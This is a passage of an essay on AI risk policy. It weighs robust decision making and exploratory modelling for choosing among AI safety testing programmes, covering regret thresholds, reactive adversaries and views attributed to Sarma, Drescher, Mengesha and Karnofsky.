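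RDM's supporters can reply that the method is designed for this situation, because analysts can run the whole range. That would help if one programme did well across almost all of it. But the analysts might have left out something important, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes that would reveal the mistake. Even influential models for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive usually come from a single team or person, and Sarma and colleagues say outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

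The losses in the table of testing programmes are also judgments, and nobody could measure a programme's effect accurately enough to tell a loss of 30 units from a loss of 37. If the split programme lost 37 units instead of 30 when misuse dominates, its largest regret would be 17, and minimax regret would pick the misuse-focused programme. The split programme would still have the lowest expected loss, but only for *q* between about 0.68 and 0.86.

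The case against the control-focused programme is much less fragile. The programme would become the minimax regret choice only if its loss when misuse dominates fell from 80 to below 30. A developer could reasonably rely on the table to reject the control-focused programme, but not to choose between the other two.

### Rapid change and people who react

The water agency in Southern California planned to check its supplies every five years. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They want analysts to follow several indicators in real time. They also accept that if the shortest forecasts are right, events could overtake much of what they recommend.

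Planning for AI threats differs from planning for floods because people react to published plans. Attackers can avoid whatever a developer is known to test for. Forecasts can also change what they predict, for instance by attracting money that speeds up AI development. In the example, the probability that loss of control will dominate might depend on which programme the developer chooses. The thresholds of 0.56 and 0.88 are based on a fixed probability, so they could be misleading.

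Drescher identifies similar problems with exploratory modelling. AI companies could use a published model to predict what think tanks will do and reach officials before they do. Think tanks that share a model might all make the same mistake. Governments and companies may also keep a signpost secret until there is no time left to prepare.

Drescher nevertheless expects no major hurdles in applying an established method to a new field. That seems too optimistic when the field has no validated model. A claim that an AI safety plan fails in 120 of 200 futures deserves less trust than a similar claim about a water plan. But a developer doesn't need a model to notice that two of its scenarios test the same safeguard.

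*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) also supports working without forecasts. Experts in many fields already handle critical decisions in unfamiliar situations by making a system sturdier or quicker to react, and the paper suggests that people working on AI risk could learn from them.

Mengesha agrees that badly chosen triggers do damage, since false alarms reduce credibility and missed warnings let harm build up. But Mengesha would rather start with imperfect arrangements than wait for better ones, because institutions need practice. The proposed registry of response plans could start small, with whichever organizations were willing to file a plan.

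Karnofsky comes closest to treating the uncertainty as a decisive objection, but he objects only to rigid promises that companies make long in advance. He still wants companies to publish what they think it would take to keep the risks low.
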